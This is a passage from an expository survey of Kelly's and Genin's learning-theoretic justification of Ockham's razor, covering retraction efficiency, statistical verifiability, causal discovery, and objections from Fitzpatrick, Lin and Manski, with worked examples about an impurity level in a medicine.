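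Kelly and Genin's remedy, in *The Topology of Empirical Simplicity*, is to restrict the theory to what they call natural questions. One requirement is that a true answer eventually becomes refutable, meaning that from then on, more data would expose it if it were false. "Linear" meets this requirement because once the data show a slope, they will eventually show any further bend too, but "even" never does. Kelly and Genin also cite a theorem that if a question has a convergent method, investigators can split its answers until some convergent method avoids cycles. The usual advice to someone with an unnatural question is therefore to ask a more detailed one.

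A natural question can still have more than one simplest answer. Suppose an experimenter takes readings only between x = 0 and x = 6, and the law is either a polynomial or a sum of waves (sines and cosines of x, 2x, 3x and so on). With enough terms, a formula of either kind can fit any finite set of readings. Once the data rule out every constant, the lowest-degree polynomial that fits and the shortest sum of waves that fits are both simplest answers, and neither is simpler than the other.

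Waiting for one of them to become the only simplest answer doesn't help, because that never happens. The investigator has to choose one, and may later have to retract it when someone who chose the other would not have had to retract. Genin and Kelly mention two ways to choose that are compatible with the razor, which are to prefer the kind of formula with fewer free parameters or the kind that has gone longest without adjustment. The efficiency argument is also weaker here. Kelly notes that when there are several simplest answers, someone who breaks the razor may no longer do worse in every class of worlds.

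### Is the definition made to fit the theorem?

Fitzpatrick says Kelly's ordering of theories from simple to complex reflects the order in which a maximally efficient method selects them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kevin Kelly* page similarly describes simplicity as reflecting nature's ability to force a scientist to revise theories repeatedly. If simplicity means only this, it is unsurprising that efficient methods prefer simple theories, and one could suspect Kelly of defining the word to make his theorem true.

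One reply is that the definition could have failed to match ordinary judgments but mostly matches them. It ranks constants as simpler than lines and lines as simpler than parabolas, and for particle reactions it leads to the accepted predictions. The topological definition provides a better reply, because it refers only to which hypotheses the data can refute. Genin and Kelly had to prove that a method without cycles must respect this order. In *Ockham, Complexity, and Truth*, Kelly also turns the complaint against his rivals, arguing that theorists who measure simplicity by program length have a definition but have not explained why a bias toward short programs helps to find the truth better than other biases would.

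These replies answer the objection that the theorem is empty, but they do not show that it justifies everything scientists call a preference for simplicity. The theorem gives no reason to prefer tidy particle families, and it sometimes favours an extra particle over none.

A more serious difficulty is that the razor's prediction depends on which question an investigator asks. An investigator who asks for the degree of y concludes from the readings at x = 1, 2 and 3 that y is constant, and expects it to be about 5 at x = 10. One who asks for the degree of z, the quantity from the start of this section, concludes from the same readings that z is constant, which makes y about 509 at x = 10. Both follow the razor and have the same guarantee about retractions. Excluding unnatural questions does not help, because adding or subtracting a fixed cubic turns each question into the other without changing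 what data can refute.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a similar worry about the mathematics of learning from data, where investigators must also order their hypotheses in advance. If the order helps only when it suits the subject, the preference for simplicity looks like an assumption about what the world is like. Norton holds that talk of simplicity only stands in for particular background facts. The paper replies that a guarantee relative to the chosen hypotheses can still justify a method for working through them.

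Kelly can give the same reply, which is reasonable so long as the choice of question can be defended independently. In Sober's example of the heated pot, the temperatures at which someone happened to take readings have no bearing on how the gas behaves. Asking for the degree of z would give those temperatures a special role in the law, so the investigator has good reason to ask about y. That reason relies on some knowledge of gases, but it does not assume that the pressure follows a simple law.

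## Does the result hold when the data are subject to chance?

In the cases so far, data could rule out a hypothesis for certain, but random samples rarely do. A fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row, so no run of heads strictly contradicts the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If Ockham's razor means keeping the simplest hypothesis compatible with the data, an investigator who followed it would call the coin fair whatever happened.

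Sober made this objection to Kelly and Schulte in a 2015 book. He thought that testing theories one at a time, simplest first, may be all right when a theory logically implies what one will observe, but he was sceptical when a theory only makes some observations more probable than others. Kelly and his colleagues had begun to address the problem before Sober wrote, by considering random choices by the investigator. They later went on to random data.

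### Methods that toss a coin

The efficiency theorem compares methods that always give the same answer to the same data. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson ask whether an investigator could do better by choosing answers at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who knows the habit, but one who picks among the three moves at random, with equal probability, loses only a third of the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. Since the theorem also compares worst cases, randomising might beat the razor in the same way.

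A random method gives each answer with some probability after any body of data, and it converges if its probability of giving the true answer approaches 1. Its expected retractions are the average number of times it gives up an answer. Its retractions in chance are the sum of the drops in its probability of giving an answer. For example, if the probability of giving the answer "constant" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 at the next reading, that counts as 0.7 of a retraction in chance. Expected retractions are never fewer than retractions in chance, because such a fall means that the method gives up "constant" at least 70% of the time.

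The two counts can differ. Suppose an investigator tosses a fair coin at every reading to decide between "constant" and no answer. The probability of "constant" is always one half, so it never drops. But at each reading after the first, the probability that the investigator said "constant" last time and withdraws it now is 1/4, which makes 25 expected retractions in 101 readings. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson calculate both counts given the answers so far, so the fault shows up in both. Once the investigator has said "constant", its probability at that reading is 1, and the next toss lowers it to one half.

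They prove that the efficiency theorem still holds, on either count, when random methods are allowed. The efficient methods are still exactly the convergent ones that are stalwart and follow the razor, now with probability 1. So in every class of worlds, an investigator who follows the razor without tossing coins has a worst case at least as good as that of any convergent random method.

Randomising helps in rock-paper-scissors because the opponent has to move without knowing the player's choice. The adversary in Kelly's proof can succeed without knowing the investigator's next answer. It waits until the probability of "constant" reaches, say, 0.999 before letting a slope show, and that probability must then fall almost to zero. The adversary can therefore force as close to one full retraction for each effect as it likes. If a rival says "linear" with probability 0.3 while a constant still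 fits, the adversary can first make the rival give up nearly all of that 0.3, in addition to the later retractions. Randomising therefore reduces the extra retraction caused by violating Ockham's razor but doesn't eliminate it.

### What random samples can establish

In this theorem, chance enters only through the investigator, and the data can still refute hypotheses outright. For random data, Popper thought that physicists treat sufficiently improbable events as ruled out, but he could not say how improbable an event must be. Genin (2018), in *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*, avoids choosing a threshold by asking which hypotheses a test could establish however low the permitted error rate is.

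A hypothesis is statistically verifiable if, for every error rate above zero, there is a method that asserts the hypothesis with probability no greater than that rate at every sample size if it is false, and with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows if it is true. "The coin is biased" is verifiable, because a large enough sample will reveal any bias. "The coin is fair" is not verifiable, because a method that is very likely to assert it when the chance of heads is 0.5 is almost as likely to assert it when the chance is 0.500001. It is statistically refutable, however, because its denial is verifiable. Genin and Kelly (2018), in *Inductive vs. Deductive Statistical Inference*, propose counting such inferences as deduction, because the probability of error can be as small as one likes.

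The topological definition of simplicity carries over once closeness is redefined. A probability distribution is close to a hypothesis if the hypothesis allows distributions that give every observable event almost the same probability. Genin proves that a hypothesis is statistically verifiable exactly when no distribution that makes it true is close to its denial. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that the limited precision of the instruments almost never affects the verdict. Genin and three co-authors (2026) return to the issue of precision in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*.

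On this definition, "the mean is zero" is simpler than "the mean is not zero". If the mean is zero, the second hypothesis is false, but no test with a guaranteed low error rate will ever refute it. A linear model is also simpler than one that adds variables to it. The definition gives "compatible with the data" a possible meaning, but it doesn't fully answer Sober. He wants evidence to favour one hypothesis over a specific rival, whereas Genin defends a method by its error rates over many possible samples.

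Some hypotheses are verifiable only in a weaker sense, called verification in the limit, which allows any number of errors along the way. A method must converge to the hypothesis, or to some more specific version of it, if the hypothesis is true, and must not do so if it is false. "The coin is fair" is verifiable in this sense. Genin proves that a hypothesis is verifiable in the limit exactly when one can divide it into a list of parts, each of which combines a verifiable claim with a refutable one.

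For example, "the chance of heads is rational" divides into "it is 1/2", "it is 1/3", "it is 2/3" and so on, each of which is refutable. A method can therefore converge to the right fraction whenever there is one. "The chance is irrational", which would be true if it were 1/√2, cannot be divided into a list of refutable hypotheses like this, so no method converges in every case to the right answer about whether the chance is rational. Simplicity cannot help with such a question, because there are no convergent methods to compare.

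### Is the mean zero?

Ideally, collecting more data makes a correct answer more likely. Genin calls a convergent method progressive if its probability of giving the true answer always rises with the sample size, whichever answer is true. Standard tests are often not progressive. In his example, a study of 100 patients has a better than 50% chance of detecting that a migraine drug works, but a study of 150 patients then has only a 40% chance of confirming it.

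Something similar happens with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In a common kind of test, we conclude that a coin favours heads only if a fair coin would produce at least as many heads no more than 5% of the time.

| Tosses | Heads needed | Probability of detecting the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 59% |
| 6 | 6 | 53% |
| 7 | 7 | 48% |
| 8 | 7 | 81% |

With six or seven tosses, allowing even one tail would put the test over the 5% limit, so each extra toss adds a chance of getting a tail and missing the bias.

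This unevenness comes from counting in whole numbers, but a deeper obstacle remains even when the data aren't counts. Suppose readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, and an investigator wants to know whether the mean is exactly zero. After n readings, the investigator says "not zero" if their average is further from zero than a cutoff, and "zero" otherwise.

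A test with a fixed error rate of 5% would never converge, because it would keep wrongly rejecting a mean of zero 5% of the time. The investigator can instead choose the cutoff so that the error rate with n readings is 0.5/√n, which is 5% for 100 readings and 0.5% for 10,000. The cutoff also shrinks towards zero, so the test eventually detects any nonzero mean.

| Readings | Cutoff | Correct if the mean is 0 | Correct if it is 0.01 | Correct if it is 0.001 |
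|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 95% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 99.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0035 | 99.95% | nearly 100% | 0.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0004 | 99.995% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If the mean is zero, the probability of a correct answer rises steadily as the sample grows. If the mean is 0.001, that probability first falls from 5% to 0.5%, because the test requires stronger evidence for "not zero" long before the sample is large enough to detect so small a mean. No convergent method can avoid some decline of this kind. If the probability of answering "not zero" falls when the mean is zero, it also falls when the mean is close enough to zero, even though "not zero" is then correct.

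Genin therefore proposes a weaker requirement. A method is α-progressive if its probability of giving the true answer never falls by more than α as the sample grows. From 100 readings on, the test in the table is α-progressive with α = 0.05, because that probability never falls by as much as 5 percentage points, whatever the mean.

A rival could say "not zero" for the first 1,000 readings, whatever they show, and then use the same test. If the mean is 0.001, the rival's probability of being right goes from 100% to about 0.5% and eventually back to nearly 100%. That makes almost two retractions in chance, compared with about one for the original test, when its answer changes from "zero" to "not zero". The pattern is the same as when a rival starts with "linear" while the readings still fit a constant.

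### How progress requires the razor

Genin proves by contradiction that every α-progressive method obeys a version of Ockham's razor. At any sample size, the method's probability of giving an answer more complex than the truth is at most α.

1. Suppose α is 0.05, but when the mean is zero, a method says "not zero" with probability 0.20 after 100 readings.
2. Because the method converges, there is a later sample size at which it says "not zero" with a probability of only 0.01 when the mean is zero.
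3. For a mean close enough to zero, both probabilities are almost the same as before.
4. For that mean, "not zero" is the true answer. Its probability falls by about 0.19, so the method is not α-progressive.

Favoring a complex hypothesis leads to a loss when the truth is complex, so the argument for starting with simple hypotheses doesn't assume that they are more likely to be true. Genin and Kelly (2018) make this point in *Simplicity and Scientific Progress* to answer the charge of circularity: "By favoring a complex hypothesis, you lose in a complex world!"

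Genin also proves that α-progressive methods exist for every α above zero if the answers can be listed so that no answer is simpler than one before it. The method tests the first answer, then "the first or the second", and so on. It stops at the first test that doesn't reject and adopts the last answer included in that test. The first test is allowed a loss of α/2, the second α/4, and so on, so that the total stays within α. Each test must also be nearly progressive itself, and much of the proof is devoted to showing that such tests exist.

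The converse of the theorem is false, because a method can obey the razor without being progressive. Suppose an investigator uses the test in the table but says "zero" at exactly 1,000,000 readings, whatever they show. This never raises the probability of an answer that is too complex. But if the mean is 1, the investigator goes from almost certainly right to certainly wrong at that sample size. The theorem also doesn't specify how quickly a method must detect a complication. Someone who says "zero" for the first billion readings and then starts testing could also be α-progressive.

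The statistical result also limits changes in the probability of each answer, not the number of times an investigator actually changes their mind. When a small mean is just becoming detectable, the probability of each answer is near one half, and the average of the readings may cross the cutoff many times. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson suspected that the expected number of retractions may have no upper limit even in this simple problem, so they preferred to use retractions in chance. Those probabilities should matter to a funding agency deciding whether to pay for a larger study, but they are less useful to an investigator who wants to know how often they will have to correct themselves.

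For random data, a full counterpart of Kelly's equivalence would show that methods that prefer simpler hypotheses retract almost as little as possible, and that other methods do not. In 2010 Kelly and Mayo-Wilson conjectured that the first half would be straightforward to prove for problems like the zero mean. They expected the second half, and questions with several effects, to be much harder. Genin's theorem doesn't settle this conjecture, because it applies only to drops in the probability of the true answer. In 2015 Genin and Kelly announced a result closer to the original aim. If a method's cycles in chance are within α of the unavoidable minimum, its probability of giving too complex an answer is also within α.

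They also simulated the problem of finding which of two means differ from zero. A Bayesian method with equal priors on the possible answers gave an overly complex answer up to about 20% of the time. Higher priors on the simpler answers reduced this to about 7%. A Bayesian could therefore give simple hypotheses higher priors to avoid needless reversals, without believing that they are more probable. But such priors would be used to control the method and would no longer express the investigator's opinion.

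### Causal arrows that reverse

Genin's main application is causal discovery, the attempt to infer causes from data without experiments. The direction of causation matters when we want to change something. In an example from Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, the number of ashtrays may predict cancer rates accurately but predict the effect of banning ashtrays very poorly.

Researchers draw causal hypotheses as graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops. Correlations can sometimes reveal which way the arrows point. If A and C are uncorrelated but each is correlated with B, and no other variables are involved, the arrows must run A → B ← C. If B caused A or C, A and C would be correlated. Correlations cannot distinguish some other graphs, such as A → B → C and A ← B ← C. In both, A and C are correlated overall but uncorrelated among cases with the same value of B. Graphs that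 imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class.

These inferences need two assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects, given its direct causes. Under faithfulness, no independence arises merely because several influences cancel exactly. Genin proves that, under both assumptions and mild conditions on the variables, an α-progressive method for finding the equivalence class exists for every α above zero. Standard methods start with few arrows and add more when tests reveal further dependences. Earlier proofs had shown only that such methods converge.

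However, even the best method may have to reverse a particular arrow. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove this in another 2010 paper, *Causal conclusions that flip repeatedly and their justification*. Suppose, for example, that sunshine improves people's mood and a good mood leads them to exercise, but heat puts them off exercising. Higher gym prices also discourage exercise very slightly.

- mood = sunshine + noise
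- exercise = 0.5 × mood − 0.49 × sunshine − 0.001 × gym price + noise

The noise is normal and independent, with variance 2 for mood and 0.5 for exercise. Sunshine and gym prices are independent normal variables with variance 1. Sunshine raises exercise by 0.5 through mood and lowers it by 0.49 directly, which leaves a correlation of only 0.01 between sunshine and exercise.

| People observed | What the data reveal | Conclusion |
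|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | exercise and sunshine each go with mood, but apparently not with each other | exercise → mood |
| 1,000,000 | exercise also goes slightly with sunshine | direction unclear |
| 100,000,000 | exercise also goes very slightly with gym prices, but mood does not | mood → exercise |

The last step works because gym prices would also be correlated with mood if exercise affected mood. The faithfulness assumption rules out influences that cancel exactly but allows influences that almost cancel, and these can mislead the investigator for an arbitrarily long time.

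As with polynomials, an adversary can do this to any convergent method, by making the correlation too weak to notice until the method is very likely to output "exercise → mood". A fifth variable and another near-cancellation can reverse the arrow again. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's theorem allows any finite number of reversals if there are enough variables. They conclude that a good method of causal discovery reverses its conclusions no more than it has to.

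This is compatible with Genin's result because his guarantee concerns the whole equivalence class. In the example, the investigator doesn't have the right class until the last stage, so the probability of giving it never has to fall far. But if the investigator's answer about the arrow alone reverses twice, it goes from right to wrong and back. The probability of giving the true direction then falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so no convergent method can be α-progressive about that arrow for any α below 1. A similar problem arises in asking whether a polynomial has even or odd degree, because adding complexity can keep switching the answer. Policymakers often need to know about one arrow, and advising them to ask about the whole graph instead doesn't remove the risk of reversals.

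The reversals depend on what one assumes about the noise. In *Statistical Decidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Models*, Genin and Mayo-Wilson (2020) show that the direction of an arrow is statistically decidable if the noise is not normal and the variables have no hidden common causes. An investigator can then withhold judgment until the data reveal the direction, and can keep the probability of reporting the wrong one at any given sample size as low as they like. The wait may be very long if the noise is nearly normal. Genin proved in 2021 that hidden common causes make the direction undecidable again.

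Faithfulness is also open to question, since it seems to assume that the world is conveniently simple. If influences could cancel exactly, two different causal graphs might produce the same data, and no method would converge to the truth in every case. In *How to tackle an extremely hard learning problem*, Hanti Lin and Jiji Zhang (2018) try to justify the usual methods without assuming faithfulness. They compare several standards of convergence for networks of categorical variables and prove that any method meeting the highest achievable standard converges to the truth at least whenever faithfulness holds. This gives investigators a reason to use methods designed for faithful networks even if they do not believe that the network they are studying is faithful. But the proof does not show that the network is faithful, and if its influences do cancel exactly, the method may settle permanently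 on the wrong graph.

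## Does an efficient method give a reason to rely on its current answer?

A company that has to print an expiry date on a medicine cannot wait for a method to converge. Suppose its chemist measures an impurity one, two and three months after production, and each reading places the level between 4.9 and 5.1 units. A level above 5.5 would harm patients. Using the razor, the chemist selects the hypothesis that the level is constant, and if that is true, the medicine will still be safe at ten months. The efficiency theorem gives the chemist a reason to adopt this answer before any other, but it is much less clear that the theorem gives patients a reason to take the medicine at ten months.

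### Trusting a theory with lives

Fitzpatrick considers this the main difficulty for Kelly's defence of the razor. The argument runs as follows.

1. Any body of data fits endlessly many theories that disagree about what will happen next, and only the razor narrows them down to one. Even our best-tested theories therefore depend on it.
2. The efficiency theorem concerns changes of mind over a whole inquiry. It gives no reason to think that today's simplest theory is true, or that it will predict better than the other theories that fit.
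3. People reasonably stake their lives on the predictions of well-tested theories, for example when they board an aircraft.
4. A justification of the razor should therefore explain why relying on those predictions is reasonable, and the efficiency theorem doesn't.

Kelly can't easily reject the first two premises. Fitzpatrick quotes him as writing that the razor "does the heavy lifting in scientific theory choice", and in *A close shave with realism* Kelly grants that the razor may point in the wrong direction in the short run. Suppose a rival to standard aerodynamics agrees with it about every flight so far but predicts that sound aircraft will start crashing tomorrow. Kelly can explain why a researcher who adopts the rival risks an extra retraction, but avoiding a retraction isn't why passengers rely on the standard theory when they board a plane.

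Fitzpatrick compares the objection to one that Salmon raised against Popper in 1981. For Popper, a theory's record in severe tests measured only past success. Salmon replied that people build bridges and prescribe medicines based on what theories predict, and that a science that made no claims about the future would be dead. Kelly goes further than Popper by arguing that we should believe the selected theory because doing so serves an efficient search for the truth. But a patient in the tenth month wants to know whether to rely on the theory now. The theorem also counts a retraction the same way whether a laboratory reading or a poisoned patient prompts it.

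One could reply that nobody has solved Hume's problem, so no account of science can justify confidence about what we haven't observed. Fitzpatrick agrees that no theory of confirmation is fully adequate, but thinks that an account that justifies no such confidence doesn't solve the problem Kelly set himself. Offering one would be like answering a sceptic about the external world without giving any grounds for believing that one has hands.

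Kelly could also say that Bayesian degrees of belief are justified when they help an investigator converge efficiently, and that they tell us how confident to be. But an investigator who chose them for that purpose would have no reason to expect predictions held with 90% confidence to come true about 90% of the time.

Knowledge of the subject can provide a better reason for confidence. Suppose the chemist knows that the impurity either stays constant or rises at a steady rate. The steepest line that fits the readings goes from 4.9 in month one to 5.1 in month three, a rise of 0.1 a month, and reaches 5.8 in month ten. The level in month ten must therefore be between 4.9 and 5.8, and the chemist can conclude this without any preference for simplicity. Fitzpatrick accepts that such restrictions can justify short-run confidence, but doubts that scientists can often use them to narrow the possibilities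 to a single theory.

He also suggests, based on Sober's work, that we could deny the first premise. Perhaps local knowledge supports many of the inferences that philosophers credit to simplicity. If so, Kelly's theorem need not explain why we trust aircraft. But the chemist's knowledge that impurities of this kind rise steadily also goes beyond anything observed, so it needs its own justification.

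The objection counts against using the theorem as a complete account of why we may rely on scientific theories. The theorem itself is unaffected, because it isn't about how well a theory predicts.

### A convenience or a connection with truth

Norton treats fewer retractions as a merely practical advantage, which would be a reason to dismiss the theorem. According to Fitzpatrick, Kelly replies that a value is epistemic (part of the pursuit of knowledge) if pursuing it promotes true belief, and that pursuing efficiency does so.

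Kelly uses this idea to build a general theory of justification called logical reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if an efficient, convergent method selects it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had proposed a different reliabilism in 1979, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Suppose nine out of ten medicines deteriorate after three months of apparently constant readings. The chemist's belief that the level is constant would then be unjustified on Goldman's theory but still justified on Kelly's, because the method remains efficient however often its early answers are wrong.

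*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) takes the same approach in defining an "inductive reason to believe" a claim. A person has such a reason only if they can settle the claim in the limit, with as few changes of mind as possible and without exceeding their own "switching tolerance". On this definition, two people with the same evidence and method can differ in whether they have a reason to believe something, because one tolerates fewer changes of mind. The reason then depends partly on the person's patience, which looks more like a practical matter than an evidential one.

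Kelly also argues that scientists should really believe the theories their methods select, because someone who never commits to a theory never forms a true belief, and someone who hesitates forms one later. However, the theorem is only about the answers scientists report. A chemist who reports "constant" as her current answer while privately doubting it has the same record of retractions as one who is convinced, so she can accept the theorem without accepting Kelly's demand for belief.

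Fitzpatrick warns critics against dismissing efficiency as merely pragmatic, and Kelly seems justified in calling it epistemic. But a method can be a good way to reach the truth without having reached it yet, so calling efficiency epistemic does not answer the objection about prediction.

### The best guarantee a problem allows

The theorem applies only where some method is guaranteed to converge given the investigator's background assumptions. Fitzpatrick asks how often scientists are in that position. Some questions have no such method even in principle. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) considers computer programs that test whether the mean of a random quantity has a certain property. A program may revise its answer any number of times, but with probability 1 it must make only finitely many errors. For some properties, no program can meet even this condition.

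This objection does limit the questions to which the theorem applies. Lin (2024), in *Unified Inductive Logic*, responds by letting the standard vary with the problem, under the slogan "strive for the highest achievable". He argues that if no method can guarantee exactly the right answer, investigators should look for one that makes the right answer very probable. If that is impossible too, they should look for one that will very probably come close. He illustrates these standards with three questions.

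| Question | Best of the three guarantees | Why no method can do better |
|---|---|---|
| Are all ravens black, if any exception would eventually turn up? | exactly the right answer in the end | this is the highest of the three |
| Is this coin fair? | exactly the right answer, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes | fair and unfair coins can produce the same endless sequence of tosses |
| What is the coin's chance of heads? | an answer as close as one likes, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes | there are more possible chances than finite records of tosses, so every method leaves some out |

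A statistician who cannot guarantee the right answer about a coin is not using a second-rate method, because no method can give a better guarantee for that problem.

*Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2024) uses the same principle to answer a complaint that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap made in 1945. His complaint, much like Salmon's, was that rules for the long run do not govern the short run. Ideally, a method would be certain to be right after an amount of evidence fixed in advance. No method can guarantee this when the question is whether the impurity is exactly constant, because a slight enough rise will fit any finite set of readings. The next best guarantee is that the method converges to the truth and is stable, meaning that it never gives up the true answer once it has it. Stability is the counterpart, for data not subject to chance, of Genin's requirement that a method be progressive,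 and it leads to the razor in the same way. Suppose a chemist says "not constant" while "constant" still fits the readings. To converge, she must eventually switch to "constant" if the level really is constant. But if the level is rising too slightly to show by the time she switches, she gives up a true answer.

Like the argument about cycles, this one does not compare worst cases but assumes that a certain kind of reversal is a fault. It also assumes that stability belongs in the ranking of standards. Lin acknowledges that the correct ranking still has to be worked out.

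Stability doesn't make the current answer trustworthy, though. If the true rise is 0.005 a month, a chemist who says "constant" is wrong now and may stay wrong for years, but she never violates stability, because she never gives up a true answer. Patients would most like a guarantee that some fixed amount of evidence makes the answer certain, but no such guarantee is possible for this question.

Patients need to know whether the level will be below 5.5 in month ten, not whether it is exactly constant. If the three readings had run from 4.94 to 5.06, the steepest line through them would have reached only 5.48. Assuming any rise is steady, the medicine would then be safe whether or not the level was constant. Asking the practical question can therefore give a reason for confidence that choosing between the two hypotheses does not.

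### Theories that agree on all possible data

When two theories make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe, even unlimited data can't separate them, so no method is guaranteed to converge to the true one. Fitzpatrick notes that scientific realists, who think evidence can justify belief in unobservable things such as atoms, sometimes use Ockham's razor to choose between such theories. Kelly is content to do without this use. He thinks that in such cases the razor can at most lead to a theory that is right about observations.

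Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, tries to offer realists more. His example is the physicist Jean Perrin's evidence for atoms, published in 1910. Atomic theory gives two ways to calculate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. One uses the random drifting of pollen grains in water, and the other uses how quickly the density of particles suspended in a liquid falls with height. If atoms exist, both calculations must give the same number. If they don't, the two results are constants in unrelated formulas, and could differ or happen to coincide.

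| Possible world | Says "atoms" while the numbers agree | Says nothing while the numbers agree | Always says "no atoms" |
|---|---|---|---|
| atoms, numbers equal | right | never answers | wrong |
| no atoms, numbers different | right eventually | right eventually | right |
| no atoms, numbers equal | wrong for ever | never answers | right |

The top and bottom rows produce the same data, so no method can be right in both. Lin therefore lowers the standard from converging in every world to converging in almost every world, where "almost every" is defined geometrically. If we plot the two numbers on a graph, the worlds without atoms fill a plane. A method that follows the razor is permanently wrong only on the diagonal line where the numbers are equal, and a line is a negligible part of a plane. Lin proves that a method must follow the razor to converge in almost every world, cover as many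 worlds as possible and be stable.

This result is weakest in how it excludes someone who always denies atoms. That person also goes wrong only on a line, which contains all the worlds with atoms. Lin treats this line as separate from the plane because a world without atoms is very different from a world with them, even if the numbers match, so missing the whole line counts as missing a substantial region. But on the definition of closeness that Genin and Kelly use for simplicity, worlds that no data can separate are as close as worlds can be. By that measure, someone who always denies atoms also converges in almost every world. The argument therefore relies on treating the existence of atoms as a large difference even where it makes no observable difference, which is close to what anti-realists dispute. The result also doesn't show that atoms are likely to exist, because "almost every" isn't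 a probability.

Lin does not expect to persuade anti-realists. They can insist that a question is worth pursuing only if some method converges in every possible world, and he suspects there may be no good argument for either minimum standard. He wants to offer undecided readers a connection between Ockham's razor and truth that doesn't already assume the razor.

This objection, like the demand for convergence, limits what the theorem covers. It does not affect the expiry date, because theories that predict all the same observations also predict the same impurity in month ten.

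### Acting without choosing a theory

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski questions whether a decision maker has to select a theory at all. He recommends keeping every theory that the data and credible assumptions allow, and looking for an action that does acceptably well whichever of them is true.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, divide such a decision into two steps. The first is to discard every dominated action, one for which some alternative does at least as well under every theory and better under at least one. The second is to choose among the rest. Usually none of them is best under every theory, so there are reasonable ways to choose but no optimal one. The maximin rule picks the action whose worst result is best. An action's regret under a theory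 is how far it falls short of the best available action if that theory is true. The minimax-regret rule picks the action whose greatest regret is smallest.

The medicine's level in month ten could be anywhere from 4.9 to 5.8. Suppose the company can print a ten-month expiry date, print a three-month one, or throw the batch away, with the following overall benefits.

| Action | Benefit if the level stays below 5.5 | Benefit if it goes above 5.5 by month ten | Worst result | Greatest regret |
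|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-month date | 100 | −200 | −200 | 270 |
| Three-month date | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Throw it away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Someone who accepts the razor's answer and acts on it considers only the first column of benefits and prints the ten-month date. If they keep both possibilities open instead, they can rule out throwing the batch away, since the three-month date is better either way. Maximin and minimax regret then both favour the three-month date.

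The two rules can lead to different choices. If a level above 5.5 only made the medicine a little less effective, the ten-month date might still bring a benefit of 60. Maximin would then favour the three-month date, because its lowest benefit would be 70 rather than 60. But the greatest regret would be 10 for the ten-month date and 30 for the three-month one, so minimax regret would favour the ten-month date, which is the choice of the person who acted on the razor's answer. The case for continuing to consider several theories is strongest when a mistake would do serious harm.

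A third option, for a person who can assign probabilities, is to compare average benefits. With the original figures, the ten-month date has an average benefit of 100 − 300p, where p is the probability that the level goes above 5.5. This is more than 70 only if p is below 10%. The efficiency theorem gives no value for p, which is Fitzpatrick's objection in numerical form.

Manski describes a real case in climate policy, where several dozen groups run their own models and the historical record does not show which is best. Modellers usually combine the results into a single forecast. In 2021 Manski and two co-authors instead applied minimax regret to a set of models, weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming under each.

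Dominitz and Manski also criticize the razor more generally, saying that the word "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Neither complaint affects Kelly, who defines simplicity exactly and does not claim that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Manski has a stronger point when he asks whether selecting one hypothesis by its simplicity leads to better decisions, a question Kelly's theorem was not designed to answer.

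However, Manski's approach depends heavily on which theories are on the list. If the list included every curve through the three readings, some curves would rise far above 5.5 between readings, so even the three-month date could bring a benefit of −200. The greatest regret for that date would then be 200, compared with 100 for throwing the batch away. Both rules would recommend throwing the batch away, and the same reasoning would apply to any medicine.

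Manski avoids this by admitting only credible theories. He writes that, in Goodman's puzzle, a scientist who knows how colour arises and assumes that physical properties are stable can reasonably find it credible that green things will stay green, but not that they will turn blue. That is sensible, but it depends on the assumption of stability, and he concedes that it may be impossible to give "credibility" a deep definition. His approach protects people from relying too heavily on the simplest credible theory, but it doesn't explain why the bizarre theories aren't credible. Fitzpatrick finds much the same gap in Kelly's account.

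The chemist can still follow both pieces of advice. She can report "constant" as her current answer, which avoids needless retractions, and recommend the three-month date until more accurate readings rule out a level of 5.5 or higher at month ten.

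## When should noisy data move us to a more complex model?

The chemist's intervals could rule out a constant level with certainty, but readings with random errors cannot. A larger family of curves always fits such readings at least as well as a smaller family it contains, so an investigator who looks only for the best fit will choose the most complex family on the list. Genin proved that good tests for moving up the list exist, but his theorems allow many different thresholds. Statisticians have worked on how to choose one since the 1970s, often aiming to predict accurately rather than to find the true hypothesis. They use "model" to mean a family of hypotheses together with an assumption about the noise.

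### Fitting the noise

Suppose the true value of y is constant, and an experimenter measures it at ten values of x, each time with normal noise of variance 1. The experimenter fits polynomials of various degrees, choosing the constants that minimize the average squared gap between the curve and the readings. The experimenter then measures again at the same ten points. With k free constants and n readings, the squared gap averages 1 − k/n for the original readings and 1 + k/n for the new ones.

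| Polynomial | Free constants | Squared gap, old readings | Squared gap, new readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| line | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| cubic | 4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| degree 9 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |

The polynomial of degree 9 passes through all ten readings, noise included. Each new reading differs from the curve by its own noise plus the noise in the old reading, which is why the squared gap is 2. This is overfitting, and it gets worse away from the ten points because a curve that passes through every reading often swings widely between and beyond them. Grünwald reports in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that experiments on real data from many sources show the same pattern.

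### When a false model predicts better

In the table, the simplest polynomial is also the true one. But a simple model can predict better even when the investigator knows it is false.

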